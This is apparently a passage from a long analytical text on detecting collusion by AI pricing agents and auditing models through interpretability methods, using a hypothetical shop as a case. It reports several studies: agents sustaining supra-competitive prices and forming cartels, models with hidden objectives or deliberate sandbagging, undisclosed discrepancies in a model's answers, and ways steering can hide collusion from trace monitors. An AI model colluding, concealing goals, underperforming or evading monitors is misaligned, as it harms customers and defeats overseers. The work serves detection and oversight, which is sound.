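The number of sellers and the type of competitor can both affect prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that agents told to value future profits raised prices by 22% with two agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. When language models faced a simpler learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 periods. In Garra's experiments, an additional active seller pushed prices below that market's competitive benchmark.

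The way a firm connects the model to its shop can also affect its pricing. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high, even for identical products, when they set one price per period and saw the raw history of competitors' prices. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and issued a set of probabilities for the next 25 periods' prices, moved their prices towards the competitive level when they faced each other. An investigator who tests Alder's model with the right prompt but the wrong kind of price history could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

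However, differences between the sellers' systems don't guarantee competition. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one agent kept returning to a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less, but both prices stayed above cost. This qualifies the result in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, because the outcome seems to depend on which systems are mixed.

Riemer and colleagues reply that the objection would count against any simulation. They add that real markets have features that help firms coordinate, such as predictable seasons and long-standing competitors, so simple markets should understate the danger. This is only partly right, because real markets can also have a fifth seller or a new entrant, which make coordination harder. Competition authorities have begun to run such simulations regardless. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann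 of Brazil's competition authority found prices above the competitive level in a two-firm market and report that the outcome varied between English and Portuguese prompts.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied local markets with few stations. According to Hartline and colleagues' summary, prices rose substantially in markets with two competitors when both had adopted the software. Stations without a local competitor saw no such increase. This matters because better demand forecasting alone should have helped those stations too.

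The study is limited as evidence about Alder because the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software, and the software was not a language model. The cause may also have been a supplier shared by competitors, rather than algorithms that learned to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, note that third parties can help cartels to coordinate and share information. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, but more accurate pricing could have that effect without coordination. They name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among recent adopters of generative AI for pricing, so field evidence on language models may follow.

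In a particular case, the investigator can check the simulation against the market in dispute. The investigator can estimate demand from Alder's records for January to March, then have copies of both shops' systems set prices for April to June. If the simulated prices rise to about £26, as the real ones did, experiments on the simulation deserve some weight, because it has passed a test it could have failed. If they stay near £21, something outside the simulation raised the real prices, and the investigator should look for it in the owners' messages as well as in the market.

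## Whether a pricing agent's instructions and reasoning reveal collusion

Even if a simulation reproduces the rise from £20 to £26, the investigator still has to find out whether anyone intended it. The obvious evidence is the instructions that Alder's owner wrote and the reasoning that the model produced before each price. Experiments suggest that instructions to collude or to avoid collusion don't reliably predict what the model then does, although the first would look damning and the second would look like a good defence.

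### What the instructions show

Riemer and colleagues varied the instructions in the pricing game, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. They ran each version 20 times for 300 periods, mostly with the small DeepSeek model, which has 7 billion weights. All the instructions in this table made long-run profit the top priority, and the ranges are 95% intervals:

| Model | Added instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
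|---|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek | None | 1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Small DeepSeek | Cooperating to raise prices is often important | 1.66 | 0.32 ± 0.11 |
| Small DeepSeek | You must collude with your competitor | 1.78 | 0.61 ± 0.10 |
| Small DeepSeek | Avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 1.55 | 0.20 ± 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | Avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.47 | 0.00 ± 0.04 |

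Telling the small model to avoid collusion raised the prices customers paid and lowered the firms' profits. The agents must have been pricing erratically, because they would have made almost the full monopoly profit if both had steadily charged 1.90. The interval for the profit gain includes zero, and high prices that earn nothing extra look more like confusion than coordination. Riemer and colleagues call this behaviour less rational, but they read too much into the result when they also present it as evidence that tacit collusion persists when firms prohibit it. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, followed the same instruction and priced almost exactly at the competitive level.

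Like an instruction against discrimination, a line against collusion in Alder's prompt is better evidence of what the owner wanted than of how the model behaves. The same is true of incriminating lines, such as the remark about cooperating to raise prices, which had no clear effect on the small model. The investigator can measure a line's effect by running the simulated market with and without it.

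An incriminating line in one firm's prompt doesn't prove an agreement, because Alder's owner could have written "never start a price war with Birch" without speaking to anyone. If Birch's prompt contains the same unusual sentence, the investigator should find out where both shops got it. It may have come from a vendor's template or from an email between the owners. *AI and collusion* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Software settings are most useful as evidence when, as in that case, they match an agreement that people made elsewhere.

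Searching prompts for suspicious words may flag the wrong prompts. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Gemini agents decide how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, the agents divided the market after two rounds, each dominating one product, but with a prompt that used phrases such as "attack strategies", they had only partly specialised by the fifth round. Each version ran for ten rounds and the prompts differed in many ways, so this is weak evidence about any particular word. But it fits Fish and colleagues' finding that ordinary business language can change prices considerably.

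A careful owner might ask the model beforehand whether it would collude. Fish and colleagues reproduce a conversation from October 2024 in which ChatGPT assured a user that it wouldn't help them collude. A saved conversation like this would be poor evidence of how the model would set prices, but it would help show that Alder's owner acted in good faith. It would also show that the owner had thought about the risk.

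The CMA advises businesses to consider stress-testing the wording of their prompts and adding explicit constraints against collusion. Firms should do both together, because a firm that added the constraint to the small DeepSeek model without testing it could have ended up charging 14% more.

### Changing the prices without changing the verdict on the traces

If a pricing agent's instructions don't show whether it is colluding, its reasoning might. Riemer and colleagues tested this by altering the small model's activations to change its prices, then checking whether its reasoning traces looked more or less collusive.

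The researchers began with ten runs under the plain instruction to maximise profit. From each period of each run, they ran ten continuations, each lasting ten more periods, and estimated the profit gain that would follow. They used these estimates to pick out 50 periods that led towards collusion and 50 that led towards competition. For each group, they averaged the model's activations while it was writing its traces, then subtracted the competitive average from the collusive one. They could add the resulting vector to the activations to steer the model towards higher profits, or subtract it to steer the model towards competition.

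The most competitive agents had an average price of 1.49 and a profit gain of 0.01, while the most collusive had an average price of 1.77 and a profit gain of 0.78. Riemer and colleagues gave the traces to a judge, another copy of the same model, and asked whether the agent was colluding. The judge's probability of answering yes was 32% for the most competitive agents and 34% for the most collusive. This rose to 42% when the prompt ordered the agents to collude, so the judge could detect more open collusion at least to some degree.

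A repeat of the exercise with seven different judges, some of them much larger models, found no significant correlation between the steering and the collusion that the judges reported. On a scale from 1 to 10, Llama 3.3 70B gave the traces steered most towards competition an average of 7.6 for collusion and those steered most towards collusion 3.2. Five of the other six judges also scored the competitive traces higher, by smaller margins. So the steering probably did change the text, but most of the judges mistook the competitive traces for the more collusive ones. The original judge also rated the traces as slightly more likely to favour a price increase as the steering became more collusive.

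Riemer and colleagues' results support the conclusion that asking a language model "is this agent colluding?" can produce useless or even reversed answers, but not their broader conclusion that reasoning traces cannot reveal collusion. The question is vague. Judges considered the passage "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price" collusive, though a shop in a fiercely competitive market might write the same thing. An investigator would do better to ask whether the agent's trace contains a prediction that a competitor will retaliate, or a proposal to cut prices temporarily to punish one.

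Steering is also an artificial intervention, since nobody adds a vector to Alder's activations in normal operation. The experiment shows that prices can change a lot while judges see no more collusion in the traces, but it can't show how often this happens without steering. Riemer and colleagues also steered the prices of larger models, but they judged traces only from the small one.

The experiment does suggest that a firm running an open model on its own computers could hide collusion by deliberately steering the model, leaving a harmless prompt and traces in the logs. An investigator should therefore ask for the software that runs the model as well as its inputs and outputs.

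### A faithful account of high prices

In *Faithful yet Collusive* (September 2026), Lee and Park compared the causes an agent mentions in its traces with the causes its market data suggest, instead of asking a judge for a verdict. They tested nine models in the two-firm pricing game.

For each agent, Lee and Park had a language model read all 300 traces and list every claim that one thing affects another, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales". They kept claims that appeared in at least five rounds and drew them as a "stated causal graph", with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They drew a second graph from the record of prices, sales and profits. It has an arrow from Birch's price to Alder's, for example, if Alder's next price can be predicted better from both agents' past prices than from Alder's alone. Economists call this Granger causality. Lee and Park added links from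 another statistical method and then compared the two graphs on four variables: the agent's own price, its competitor's price, its sales and its profit.

Their score is

C = (3J + 2φ + 1) / 6

where J is the share of all the links in either graph that appear in both, and φ is the share of those common links that point the same way. Suppose Alder's traces contain three links and its market data show three, with two in common. There are four different links altogether, so J is 0.5. If both common links point the same way, φ is 1 and the score is 0.75.

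Lee and Park found no significant relationship between faithfulness and collusion across nine models, but that is too few to rule one out. GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness score, 0.94, and a profit gain of 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to monopoly profits, with a profit gain of 0.98 and a faithfulness score of 0.68.

A faithful trace can accompany a collusive price because the graph records which factors matter but not what the agent is trying to do with them. An agent that undercuts Birch and an agent that raises its price to follow Birch's may both write, correctly, that Birch's price affects their own.

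Lee and Park therefore looked at intent separately. They used word lists to label each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and labelled each price by whether it was below, above or close to the competitor's previous price. They then measured how far the two sets of labels differed, on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.03, Sonnet 4.5 0.10 and GPT-5 0.23, while most of the open models scored above 0.3. Lee and Park accept that someone could identify coordination from the Claude models' traces alone. This is hard to reconcile with their paper's subtitle, which states that monitoring such reasoning "cannot detect" collusion.

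Both measures work poorly on a stable cartel. If two agents settle on a high price and stay there, prices move so little that a causal link is hard to detect, and even an accurate trace may score badly. This may have happened to Sonnet 4.5 in a version with three firms. In one run shown in the paper, it settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds. In another, the data showed only one link between the firms, although the traces mentioned all six. The intent labels have a similar problem, because two agents holding the same monopoly price would count as neutral. An experiment in which a script cuts Birch's price for one night avoids this problem by adding the price movement missing from the market record.

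An agent may also write different things for different readers. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three models' private notes, public justifications and answers on a disclosure form while a simulated regulator supervised their prices. The form was the most informative, but none of these texts reliably revealed the agent's strategy.

Sometimes an agent's text clearly reveals collusion. Futurism reports on a simulation by Andon Labs in which AI agents ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" Unlike the agents in most pricing games, these could communicate with each other directly, so an investigator would also have had their messages.

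### Text as one cause among several

These findings may seem to conflict with the implantation experiment, in which Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plans and its prices changed. That experiment suggests that the text affects the price, yet in these findings the price changed a lot without the text looking different to a judge.

The implanted plans affected the next price, and the steering experiment showed that something besides the trace's apparent meaning can also move prices. The effect sizes are consistent with both influences. The implanted sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.04, while moving from one steering extreme to the other raised them by 0.27, though the two experiments used different models.

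For Alder, the investigator should therefore measure how much of the price rise a piece of text accounts for. Suppose the simulated market gives an average price of £25.40 with the model's June notes, which mention avoiding a price war, £24.90 with neutral notes in their place, and £22 when January's instructions are restored. The June notes raised the average by only 50p. The change in instructions had a much larger effect, even if the new wording looks innocent, so the investigator should ask who made that change and why.

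### The case for certifying pricing models

Riemer and colleagues think neither prompts nor traces can be trusted, so they want regulators to test how models behave before firms let them set real prices. A firm would need a certificate for any reasoning agent that makes market decisions. The tests would be secret and change often, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. Regulators would run the agent against copies of itself and against opponents known to be collusive or competitive, and measure its profit gain. The agent would also have to price sensibly near the competitive level, because an erratic agent could otherwise pass by earning too little. The certificate would cover a fixed prompt template, and a firm would lose the certificate if it changed the prompt, retrained the model or steered the model.

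Riemer and colleagues would go further and assume that a firm using such an agent intends to collude unless it can show that the agent doesn't undermine competition. This is the weakest part of their proposal. GPT-5.4 priced competitively after one added instruction, so the assumption would be wrong about some firms, and a criminal court would be unlikely to accept it in place of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Certification doesn't need the assumption, because a law can require a safety test without accusing the firms that take it.

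The proposed certificate is based on prices and profits, but as *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out, prices alone cannot show how agents would react to a price cut. A regulator using the certificate could therefore reject an agent that is merely bad at finding lower prices. That may be acceptable if the aim is to protect customers, but the regulator shouldn't describe the rejected agent as collusive. Adding a test in which an opponent suddenly cuts its price would help to distinguish such agents from collusive ones.

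Some enforcers think existing law is sufficient. Glad, the US antitrust official, argues that collusion through software leaves more evidence, because every query to a pricing model is logged and every change of settings is timestamped. More people could also report it. A traditional cartel might involve a few executives, whereas engineers, data scientists and account managers may all see how a pricing system works. In January 2026 the Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online car auctions.

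Riemer and colleagues reply that this evidence will be missing when independent agents reach high prices by themselves. They are right about Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because logs cannot reveal an agreement that nobody made, but they are less convincing about the law in general. In the UK, the CMA may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing that the firms reached a common understanding. But certification would come earlier than such an investigation, which takes place after customers have paid the higher prices and still requires the CMA to work out why prices are high.

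Another experiment tested whether penalties would deter the agents directly, by having a separate copy of the model fine them for anticompetitive pricing. The profit gain fell only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.39. This isn't strong evidence against ordinary enforcement, because real fines fall on owners, who can switch to a different model.

Another objection is that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. A human manager may lawfully watch Birch's prices and decide not to undercut them, but Alder would need a certificate before a model could do the same. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is difficult, unstable and hard to verify, and that AI agents remove those limits. If true, that is a good reason to treat the two differently. But the study didn't compare its agents with human managers, and the average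 profit gain in its experiments fell from 0.44 with two agents to 0.15 with three, so it is unclear how much better than people these agents are at sustaining high prices in markets with several sellers.

Holding pricing models to a stricter standard than human managers is reasonable if testing the models is cheap and accurate. Thousands of shops may use the same model, and a regulator can test that model in a way that it can't test thousands of managers. At present, the tests would be neither cheap nor accurate, because prompts affect prices so strongly that each new template would need its own test, and small shops would bear much of the cost. A regulator could begin with vendors that supply pricing agents to many competing firms, where one test would cover the most customers.

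A certificate would give the investigator in Alder's case a tested prompt and model version to compare with the ones in the June logs. It would not help the investigator find out whether the two owners agreed on £26 by telephone and overrode whatever their certified models recommended.

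## Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the weights can look for causes in a model's activations as well as in its behaviour. The matched pairs showed that Alder's hiring model passed 49% of applications with a man's name and 43% of those with a woman's, but not how the name affected the decision. Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations represent and what they do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from understanding whole networks, previously its main aim, to more immediate problems, including forensic investigations of models that misbehaved. It made this change partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

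### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. To find out whether the hiring model represents an applicant's sex when the application gives only a first name, the auditor could take 2,000 applications from people whose sex is known. The auditor runs each one through the model and records the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token before the decision. Using 1,500 of the applications, the auditor then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

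P(woman) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If w·h + b is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is 0.88. The other 500 applications show how accurate the probe is on cases it hasn't seen.

The probe could be right 96% of the time even if the model doesn't take sex into account, because the name is in the prompt and a network can carry it forward without using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers have trained accurate probes even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found an apparent brain response to the photographs because the analysis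 did not correct for the number of comparisons.

The auditor can guard against this by training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If that probe is right 90% of the time, the 96% is very little evidence of what the hiring model learned. A probe may also learn something that only correlates with the property. If the women in the sample mention part-time work more often, the probe may detect those mentions instead of gender.

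### Features and neurons

A probe can find only the property that the auditor chose. A sparse autoencoder avoids that choice by splitting activations into a large number of parts, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction in the activations, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct activations from a large body of text accurately, with a penalty for using many features at once. There may be tens of thousands of features, but most have a strength of zero on any given token. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and labels the feature, for example, "gaps in employment". When the auditor runs an application through the model, the auditor gets a list of active features with their labels and strengths.

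The label on a sparse autoencoder feature is an interpretation and can be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "gaps in employment" might respond mostly to maternity leave. A concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no feature. Sparse autoencoders have also produced sensible-looking features from networks with random weights, so they need the same control as probes.

Researchers turned to these features because individual neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. A neuron is a unit in the layers between attention operations, and its activation is one number. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this view was largely mistaken. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, though the figure depends on what counts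 as one job. Two other papers provide evidence for the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to another model, which could then distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

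This helps auditors, because neurons come with the model and need no extra training. But understanding what neurons do together is much harder than understanding each one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Nobody can read that many descriptions for every word of a job application. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

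### Describing activations in words

Another approach is to train a language model to put activations into words. *LatentQA* describes a model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations, and researchers now call such models activation oracles. The auditor records activations from the audited model, adds them to the oracle's activations at reserved positions, and asks a question such as "Does the model think the applicant is a woman?"

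Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested four oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word but never write it. The oracles named the word in 17% to 65% of samples. Their stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one pair of examples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better. The right answer came back 75% of the time, while in the example the oracle got wrong, the most common answer came back only 10% of the time.

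The choice of layer also made a large difference. One oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time with activations from the middle layer. An auditor who tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no secret.

Oracles can fail in ways that are hard to notice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented answers, vague answers and text inversion among the problems. In text inversion, an oracle recovers the original text from the activations and answers from that text. If asked about the applicant's sex, it might recover the name Joan and infer that the applicant is a woman, whether or not the hiring model had inferred this. An oracle's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation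 Awareness* (2026) describes asking a two-answer question with the answers in both orders and averaging the results. An oracle's failure to mention something is only weak evidence of its absence, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without being asked a question, so a leading question cannot shape the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in a few sentences and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation was to the original, the higher the reward.

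These descriptions still contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific claims, and that claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. But they could check only claims about the text. If a description of Alder's model includes "doubts about the applicant's commitment", the auditor has no original text to compare it with.

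### Tracing one output

The methods so far describe what activations contain. Circuit tracing estimates which parts contributed to a particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model had given a false account of how it added 36 and 59. The auditor chooses one prompt and one output token. Software then lists the features active on each token and estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect later features and the output. It drops the weakest links and draws the rest as an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt through the features to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons can replace features, so the auditor doesn't need to train an autoencoder.

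Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to investigate how Claude Opus 4.6 answered an arithmetic problem. The model had to use a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool returned anything, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. A similar graph for 14 June could help show whether Alder's £26 came mainly from Birch's price or from Alder's own price the night before.

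The descriptions of the model's activations in this case also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. That is plausible, but the absence of earlier signs is weak evidence because the tool can miss things.

A graph explains one output for one prompt, and it covers only the part of the computation that the method captures. To explain a 6-point gap across 400 pairs of applications, the auditor would need many graphs and a way to combine them. The links in a graph are also estimates, so the auditor needs to test any important link directly.

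### Whether the model uses the information

A sign that almost always accompanies a behaviour may do little to cause it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) noticed that a version of DeepSeek-R1 often refused to answer after an empty reasoning trace, and that 96% of its refusals came with one. But when they forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions that the model would normally answer, it refused only three. An empty trace was therefore not enough to produce a refusal, though its effect might be larger for sensitive questions.

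Auditors can run the same kind of test on activations. Ablation removes something and checks whether the output changes. If v is the direction that a probe found, scaled to a length of one, the auditor replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

and lets the model continue. Steering adds a multiple of v instead. Suppose the auditor reruns the 400 pairs of applications and gets these pass rates:

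| Change to the activations | Men's versions | Women's versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 43% | 6 points |
| Direction for sex removed | 48% | 47% | 1 point |
| Random direction removed, average of 20 | 49% | 43% | 6 points |

Removing the direction for sex almost closes the gap, while removing random directions does not change it. Unlike the probe's 96% accuracy, this is good evidence that the model uses that direction. The direction may overlap with others, such as one for nursing experience, so the auditor should also check that the model still separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

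A gap that stayed at 6 points wouldn't have cleared the model. Networks often contain several routes to the same output, and when researchers block one, others can compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the hydra effect. The matched pairs had already shown that the name matters, so the auditor would have to conclude that some of the name's influence took another route.

Steering tests whether adding a vector to a model's activations is enough to change its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that included a rule rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the autoencoder's description of the activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two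 to the model's activations produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. The random vector was a check on whether any disturbance would have the same effect. However, the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

A successful steering experiment, like the one in which Riemer and colleagues raised a pricing agent's prices, doesn't prove that the model uses the same direction when it isn't being steered.

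### Blind audits

Blind exercises are a better test, because in all these examples the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had read invented documents about the flaws of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit those flaws, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

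The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data may have mattered more, so their success is weaker evidence for white-box access than it first appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work in which AI agents audited the same model. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The autoencoder may have served mainly to search for incriminating documents.

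In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had agents audit the model without its training data. Agents that could read descriptions of the activations found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the descriptions succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress, although at least 85% of the audits that used the descriptions still failed. The researchers took the descriptions from a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

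Marks and colleagues' exercise had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false positives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. One team prepared five models. Two hid their abilities in certain tests, and the other three were harmless but could have odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes to find the models that were hiding abilities. They found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly.

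The probes did better than the transcripts at detecting one of the guilty models, but habits such as using double negatives also triggered false alarms. The auditors had trouble judging which results to trust. With one team of auditors and so few models, the exercise can't provide a general error rate, but it does show that a signal for deception can respond to a harmless quirk of style.

### Interpretability tools against plain questioning

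In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent did best with a tool that generated varied prompts. Tools that used activations helped with some models and hurt with others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the milder training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by about 4 points, perhaps because they distracted the agent from better questions.

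Steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate the most, from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A confession obtained by steering Alder's model would therefore be very weak evidence.

Even when the autoencoder's output is accurate, it may not help the audit. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent never worked out what they meant. For a model biased against AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the number of successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but the simpler method of generating many varied prompts raised it to 15 in 16.

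These rankings could change with better tools and more capable agents. They also depend on the test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that a test model's interpretability depends strongly on how it was trained. Researchers usually plant one behaviour through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a bias absorbed gradually from billions of pages. Alder's hiring model probably absorbed its bias gradually, so the benchmarks may understate how hard such a bias is to find.

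### Access, cost and conflicting explanations

Few investigators will be able to use these methods without help. Alder rents its model, so it has no weights to hand over, and the provider may refuse to release them. An authority could ask the provider to run the tests, but the provider has an interest in the result. The authority should at least choose the prompts and include some for which it already knows the answer.

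Computing requirements limit how much of a case an auditor can examine. Training a natural language autoencoder for one open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips. The trained autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so applying it to more than about ten thousand tokens of text is impractical. Alder's nightly prompt would fit within that limit, but the full record of an agent that had worked for several days would not. The auditor would have to choose which passages of that record to examine, and should explain how they chose them.

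The choice of method can also change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and cites exhaustive studies of very small networks that found many such explanations. One expert might trace the rejection of a woman's application to "gaps in employment" and another to "part-time work", each with a convincing graph. They could settle the matter by finding applications with gaps but no part-time work, predicting how the model will treat them, and then running them through the model.

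### What a finding needs before anyone relies on it

An auditor who believes that the "gaps in employment" feature causes the difference between men's and women's pass rates should write down a prediction before testing it. For example, the auditor might predict that removing the feature will cut the gap from 6 points to less than 2 on 400 new pairs of applications, without changing the men's pass rate by more than 2 points. The prediction should name the layer and the strength of the intervention, because trying twenty combinations and reporting the best would repeat the error that the salmon study demonstrated.

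The auditor then removes the feature and measures the gap, and for comparison does the same with other features that are active about as often and as strongly. If removing a feature labeled "foreign languages" also closes the gap, the first feature's label has little to do with the result. Repeating the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights would show whether the method finds a plausible feature even in a model that has learned nothing.

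An error rate for the whole procedure is the hardest thing to supply, because measuring it requires models already known to be biased or fair. The auditor could train 20 copies of the model to favour men because of gaps in employment and another 20 to treat both sexes alike, then have a colleague analyse them without knowing which is which. If the colleague flags 16 of the biased copies and 3 of the fair ones, a flag is about five times as likely for a biased model as for a fair one. But with only 20 fair copies, the true false alarm rate could be from about 3% to 38%, and at 38% a flag would be only about twice as likely for a biased model.

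## Telling a decision from an instruction in internal signals

Suppose Alder's and Birch's pricing agents can exchange messages, and on 13 June Birch's agent proposes that both shops hold the light at £26. Alder's model now has a proposal to collude in its context, and it might accept or reply that it sets its own prices. Activations depend on everything in the context, so a probe for collusion could give a high score in either case. The score is evidence of intent only if it is higher when the model accepts than when it refuses.

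### Near-perfect scores on NARCBench

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, first published April 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of simulated group tasks for testing whether activations reveal collusion. In its main part, four copies of a language model form a committee that chooses between two options. One committee, for example, decides which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusion version, two members get a private instruction to favour the patient with the worse prognosis, because the hospital's largest donor wants it, and they plan their approach in a private channel. All four then discuss the case in public and vote. In the control version, nobody gets the instruction. The fifty scenarios come from seventeen fields.

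The researchers recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages and trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest members. They combined the four members' scores in several ways, for example by taking the highest. On fields left out of the training, their best methods separated collusion runs from control runs with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models tested. Results were worse on tasks with a different structure, such as code review and stock picking. On those tasks, the best method for one model caught only 38% of collusion runs at a false alarm rate of 1%.

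Every colluder in these experiments had received the instruction and no honest member had, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. To reduce this risk, Rose and colleagues varied the names and wording, gave some honest members an aggressive manner, and sent all four members the same final request. But the colluders' instruction stayed in their context while they wrote. The researchers also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest members, and it scored near chance. That rules out a fault that would separate any two groups, but it can't rule out a probe that detects the instruction, because neither half had received it.

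Research on lying has the same problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common recipe, which pairs the same factual statement with either an honest or a dishonest system prompt and trains a probe to tell which prompt the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how often the label "told to lie" matches the fact "lied" when the two instructions are equally common:

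match = ½ [(1 − h) + d]

where h is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d is how often it lies under the dishonest one. If the model always complies, the match is 1, and no test on those cases can tell a lie detector from an instruction detector. If it never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the dishonest one, the match is 0.8. The other 20% of cases, in which the model received the dishonest instruction and told the truth, are the ones that could tell the two detectors apart.

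Rose and colleagues removed cases of this kind to keep their labels accurate. They dropped every collusion run in which the two instructed members did not both vote for their target or showed no sign of coordinating, which left 36 of the 50 runs. In the first version of their paper, they identified the missing comparison, an agent that knows about the scheme but takes no part in it, and left it for future work.

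### Agents that received the instruction and refused

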